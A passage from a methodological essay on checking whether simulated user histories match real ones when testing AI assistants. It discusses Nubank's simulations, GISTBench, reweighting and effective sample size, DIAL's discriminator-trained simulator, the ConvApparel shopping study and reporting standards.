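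Nubank then used Snowglobe to develop a successor that handles a wider range of card requests. The researchers simulated five versions, and the last had the lowest rate of unnecessary transfers to human staff, at 16.0% compared with 22.4% for the first. In a live test against the old assistant, the successor's share of sessions resolved without a request for human help was 4.9 percentage points higher, and its customer satisfaction score was 36.69 points higher. Some of that improvement may come from the wider range of requests it could handle.

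In a second round, the researchers screened 29 configurations of freely downloadable models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose a version of Qwen3.5 to replace GPT-5.2, improved its prompt and tested it live. The share of sessions resolved without human help rose by another 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

These results show that the simulation helped find good candidates, which is what Nubank needed, but not that it rejected the right ones, because real customers never used the candidates it screened out. Alcobaça and colleagues also say that simulating the tools leaves persistent state untested, so the live gains are not evidence about simulated memories or files that build up over weeks.

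### Rankings from pooled activity records

Results from activity records are similar. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models infer people's interests from the short videos they watched, liked or skipped. To protect privacy, the researchers built synthetic users by pooling 30 days of activity from at least ten real people with shared interests, shuffling it and drawing a sample.

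The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.67 between how eight models rank on the benchmark's own measures and how they rank when users say what interests them. It cites this as evidence that pooling did not distort the results. But the figure comes entirely from 593 real users, so it supports the measures more than the synthetic users.

A more direct check is to compare the published scores of the same eight models on synthetic and real users. On the main measure, which credits models for finding interests that the activity supports, the rank correlation is about 0.69. Much of this correlation comes from two small models that do badly on both, and among the other six it is only about 0.31. Scores on synthetic users also don't match those on real users. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest score of any model on synthetic users, 67.8%, but scored 27.7% on real ones.

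### Why a ranking can survive a poor match

A ranking depends only on differences between versions, so errors that affect every version equally cancel out. In the notation used earlier, $P(k)$ and $Q(k)$ are the shares of each kind of state in deployment and in the test. If $f_A(k)$ and $f_B(k)$ are the probabilities that versions $A$ and $B$ fail in a real state of kind $k$, and $g_A(k)$ and $g_B(k)$ are the same for constructed states, then

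$$\text{true difference}=\sum_k P(k)\big(f_A(k)-f_B(k)\big),\qquad \text{measured difference}=\sum_k Q(k)\big(g_A(k)-g_B(k)\big).$$

If constructed states make both versions fail 10 percentage points more often than real ones do, the measured difference between them is unaffected, but each measured failure rate is 10 points too high. If version $A$ also fails less often than $B$ in every kind of state, the test will rank them correctly whatever mix of states it contains.

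OpenAI's forecasts of direction benefit from comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. For example, harassment rose from 32.0 to 70.4 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The simulated rate also rose, from 27.5 to 38.6, though the second figure was little more than half the true rate.

A test can rank two versions in the wrong order when each version is better in different states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that version $A$ fails in 4% of short histories and 10% of long ones, while version $B$ fails in 5% and 6%. $A$ does better on a test with only short histories. But if 30% of the states in deployment have long histories, $A$ fails 5.8% of the time and $B$ only 5.3%. With these failure rates, the test ranks the versions incorrectly whenever long histories make up more than 20% of real use.

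Existing studies can't show how often versions swap order like this after weeks of use. WildChat is mostly short chats, Nubank's simulated customers sent at most eight messages, and GISTBench shuffles a month of activity, which removes any change over time. Some of OpenAI's replayed conversations are long, but Williams and colleagues don't report whether forecasts were less accurate for the long ones.

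## What can testers do when the comparison finds a gap?

The easiest response is to reweight the existing histories, which corrects known differences in frequency. Testers can also generate new histories, or train the generator until a discriminator often fails to identify its output as synthetic. These methods can fix more kinds of gaps, but if testers adjust a generator to match their own measures, they can no longer use those measures as evidence that its histories resemble real ones. The experiments below involve short shopping chats and single sessions with a mental-health chatbot, not histories that cover weeks.

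### Reweighting

Suppose that 10% of 1,000 synthetic histories are long, compared with 40% of real ones. Testers can give each kind of history $k$ the weight

$$w(k)=\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)},$$

its share in real use divided by its share in the test set. Long histories get a weight of $0.4/0.1=4$ and short ones $0.6/0.9=2/3$. If the system fails in 10 of the 100 long histories and 18 of the 900 short ones, the raw failure rate is 2.8%. The weighted rate is $(10\times4+18\times\tfrac23)/1{,}000=5.2\%$.

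Testers can use importance weighting, which reweights the synthetic test results to match the mix of states in deployment. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) explains that this method assumes that only the mix of inputs differs and that outcomes for a given input stay the same. For this assumption to hold here, a long synthetic history must cause failure as often as a long real one.

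Weighting also reduces precision, because 100 long histories now determine 40% of the result. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{100\times4^2+900\times(2/3)^2}=500.$$

The 1,000 weighted histories give about as precise an estimate as 500 with the right mix. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that this is only a rule of thumb, because the formula uses only the weights and doesn't account for what testers are estimating. With the failure rates above, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 325 histories with the right mix. If short histories failed 5% of the time and the others never failed, it would be as precise as one from about 1,530.

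The formula also does not measure whether the histories differ. If testers include each of the 100 long histories six times, the set has 600 long histories out of 1,500, or 40%. Every weight is then 1 and the formula gives 1,500, but the set contains only 100 different long histories.

Weighting on many features quickly becomes impractical. For large samples, the effective sample size is approximately the number of histories divided by the average squared weight (*Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation*, 2026). In the example, the average squared weight is 2. With five independent features that each have the same mismatch, it rises to $2^5=32$, and the effective sample size falls to about 31. With ten such features, the effective sample size is about one. Testers should therefore weight on the few features most likely to affect failure.

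### States that no weight can supply

If a kind of state never appears in the synthetic set, $Q(k)$ is zero, so no weight exists for it. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that reliably estimating error on the target population then requires further assumptions.

In the earlier trigger example, 5% of real histories contained a remark that the generator never wrote, and the system failed in 1% of the histories without it. Even testers who knew how common the remark was could conclude only that the overall failure rate was between $0.95\times1\%=0.95\%$ and $0.95\%+5\%=5.95\%$. The actual rate was 3.5%. To narrow the range, testers would have to write histories with the remark and run the system on them.

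A kind of history that is almost missing from the synthetic set causes a similar problem. If two of the 1,000 synthetic histories contained the remark, each would get a weight of 25, and a failure in either one would raise the estimated failure rate by 2.5 percentage points. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) describes such gaps as common in finite samples, even when every kind of case is possible in principle.

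### Generating toward target frequencies

Testers can instead write 500 more long histories. This also gives 600 long histories out of 1,500, but all 600 are different and the test set needs no weights.

Testers should set targets for combinations of features rather than for each feature separately. For example, they can pick a real history at random, record its length, number of topics and number of corrections, and ask the generator for a new history with those values. They then measure the result and try again if it misses the targets. They should count the discarded attempts, because a generator that rarely produces long histories with many corrections may produce them only when it writes an unusual kind of story.

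Testers can mix the output of simulators with different weaknesses, or give the generator real code and tool definitions. Fixing one feature can make others worse, as happened with the more detailed personas in realsim, so testers need to repeat the whole comparison after each change.

### Training against a discriminator

Target frequencies help only with differences that testers have thought to measure. *DIAL* describes how to train a user simulator on whatever differences a discriminator finds. Its developers used the method to simulate users of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot.

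They first trained a Llama model on 160,000 real sessions to write the user's next message. The model received up to 15,000 tokens of context, made up of the user's profile, summaries of earlier sessions and some recent messages. This gives the simulated user more history than most simulators provide, although each run produces only one session.

The developers then carried out three rounds of further training, each with the same steps:

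1. The simulator talks to chatbots in new sessions.
2. A new discriminator learns to distinguish these sessions from real ones. After each user message $t$, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the session is real.
3. Each message gets a score for how much it changed that estimate:

$$r_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

4. At the messages with the highest and lowest scores, the simulator writes eight alternatives. The developers pair a high-scoring alternative with a low-scoring one, and keep the pair only if the first made the session look more real and the second made it look less real.
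5. Training on these pairs makes the simulator more likely to write messages like the better one.

The developers train a new discriminator each round because a simulator trained continuously against a fixed one could learn to exploit its blind spots.

To see whether the simulator helped predict real problems, the developers ran it with 14 versions of the chatbot. GPT-5 labeled problems in the chatbot's messages, such as being dismissive or going in circles, and the developers compared the rates with those in real sessions. Four people also tried to pick the real session from pairs containing one real and one simulated session.

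| Simulator | Correlation with real problem rates | KL divergence between types of problem | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the three rounds | 0.53 | 0.67 | 67% |
| After round 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 64% |
| After round 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 56% |
| After round 3 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 55% |

This is some of the best evidence that making a simulator harder to detect can also make it more predictive. The gain was in predicting which chatbots had more problems, and of what kind, rather than in the average problem rate, which was already close to the real 3.02% of messages before the three rounds.

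The size of the gain is uncertain. With only 14 chatbots, the correlation of 0.82 has a 95% interval of about 0.51 to 0.94, and the correlation of 0.53 has one of about 0 to 0.83. Each simulator also comes from a single training run. The problem labels are weak too. In 100 real sessions, a human reviewer agreed with only 45% of the problems GPT-5 had flagged, and nobody checked GPT-5's accuracy on simulated sessions.

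The final discriminator accuracy was near-random, as the abstract describes it, only early in a session. For two of the refined simulators, accuracy was 53% to 54% after one user message and 87% to 90% after 25. This matters for long-run states, where a discriminator would have far more than 25 messages.

*DIAL* also reports that simulation reproduced the result of a live experiment in which an attempt to reduce problems increased them. The published figures support this claim less strongly than the text suggests. In simulation, the problem rate rose for all three chatbots. With real users, it rose significantly for one, rose slightly for another and fell slightly for the third. This check also used the simulator from before the three rounds, so the result is not evidence for training against a discriminator.

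### Why a tuned feature stops being evidence

A match on correction density before any tuning suggests that the generator has captured something about how people use the product, so its output may be realistic in other ways too. If testers adjust the prompt until correction density matches, the match shows only that the adjustment worked, and the simulated users may still object at the wrong moments.

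Testers who try many prompts and keep the one that looks best will also tend to underestimate its gap, because of chance. Suppose they try 20 prompts, each of which would in the long run produce a share of long histories 10 percentage points below the real share. With 100 histories per prompt, each measured share has a standard error of about 5 points. The prompt that looks best will typically appear only about 1.5 points off, but a fresh batch from it would be about 10 points off on average.

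A discriminator can also stop being a useful check once the simulator changes. Meshi and colleagues trained one on real shopping conversations and conversations from a simulator that had only been prompted. They then applied it to a second simulator, which had been trained on human conversations. It identified only 4% of the second simulator's conversations as simulated, and gave them an average probability of 0.96 of being human. A new discriminator trained on the second simulator identified all of them, so testers who kept using the old one would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

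The remedy is to set some evidence aside before generating anything, and to use it only once, at the end:

- Held-out features are ones that no prompt, target or training signal mentions. They should include some that probably affect behavior, such as how often users return to an old topic after a correction.
- Held-out users supply no examples, personas or target frequencies. A match with them shows that the generator has not merely copied the people it was built from.
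- A held-out period, usually the most recent, shows whether the match survives changes in how people use the product.

If the final check fails and testers use its results to improve the generator, they need new held-out data for the next check. This is hard when records are scarce. Setting aside a third of the 65 people with memory entries in Dash and colleagues' study would provide about 22 people for the final check, too few to confirm a close match.

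### Testing under changed conditions

Even a match with held-out users may depend on the assistant they used. Meshi and colleagues could test for this because their dataset, ConvApparel, covers both a good and a bad shopping assistant.

Participants looked for clothes and shoes, and used the bad assistant for about one task in five. It misread keywords, dwelt on unimportant details, offered irrelevant fun facts and had a deliberately poor product search. After each task, participants recorded how they felt at each turn. They reported frustration in 16% of turns with the bad assistant and 6% with the good one.

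Meshi and colleagues tested three simulators based on Gemini models. One had only a prompt, one also received three similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and one was fine-tuned on the human conversations. Each simulator produced 300 conversations with each assistant, and the researchers evaluated these conversations in three ways.

The first was a comparison of population statistics. These are some of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances from people who used the good assistant, with the distance between two sets of 300 human conversations as a baseline:

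| Feature | Prompt only | With examples | Fine-tuned | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.791 | 0.343 | 0.622 | 0.033 |
| User's words | 0.461 | 0.419 | 0.230 | 0.045 |
| Stating preferences | 0.250 | 0.097 | 0.267 | 0.017 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.305 | 0.197 | 0.183 | 0.095 |

The simulators that drew on human conversations were closer to people on most features but still far from the baseline, especially in length. The baseline may be slightly too strict because Meshi and colleagues split the data by conversation, not by person.

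The second was a human-likeness score, the probability a trained discriminator gives that a conversation is human. Simulated conversations averaged 0.004, and the discriminator was 99% accurate overall. A classifier using only single words and word pairs reached 92%, so much of the difference was in vocabulary.

The third was counterfactual validation, in which Meshi and colleagues built simulators using only conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. Like real users, these simulators showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations. The prompt-only simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient. With the bad assistant, the simulator given examples was closer to people than the prompt-only one on 10 of 11 features, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer on 9.

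Closeness under the new condition is not quite the same as a realistic reaction, though. Suppose people object in 10% of turns with a good assistant and 25% with a bad one, while simulated users object in 20% with both. The simulation is only 5 points off for the bad assistant, but it misses the whole 15-point change. Testers should therefore compare the changes directly:

$$\big(\text{simulated}_{\text{bad}}-\text{simulated}_{\text{good}}\big)-\big(\text{human}_{\text{bad}}-\text{human}_{\text{good}}\big).$$

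In the published tables, the simulator fine-tuned without the bad assistant's conversations matched that assistant's users more closely than the simulator fine-tuned on both assistants' conversations. It was closer on eight features, tied on two and further away on one. This is hard to explain, since training on the bad assistant's conversations should have helped, and it suggests that differences between training runs may be as large as the effect under study.

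The evidence on emotions is also limited, because a model inferred the simulated users' frustration from the text. That model exaggerated the difference between the two assistants, and its ratings correlated only weakly with what participants said they felt (Kendall's tau of about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human observers did no better. Most of the conversations lasted three turns or fewer, so the evidence doesn't show how people react to a change after weeks of use.

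Testers can run a similar test for long-run states when an update changes a product's memory. They can build their generator from records that predate the update, run it with the new version, and check whether the simulated histories change as the real ones did.

### What a report of the comparison should state

Readers can judge a claimed match only if the report includes the following:

- The reference sample: which product and users it covers, how many people, the dates, and whom the selection left out.
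- The features and equivalence margins that testers fixed before seeing the results, the reason for each margin, and any features they added later.
- How they made the final set, including how many prompts or generators they tried, which features they tuned, and any weights along with the effective sample size.
- The same distances between two groups of real users and, if possible, between two periods.
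- The labeler's sensitivity and specificity, measured separately on real and synthetic histories.
- Results for held-out features, users and periods, including the ones that did not match, and the accuracy of a newly trained discriminator.
- The use that the match is meant to support. To justify ranking versions, testers should report how often earlier tests put versions in the right order. To justify estimating a failure rate, they should report how far earlier estimates were from the rates in deployment.
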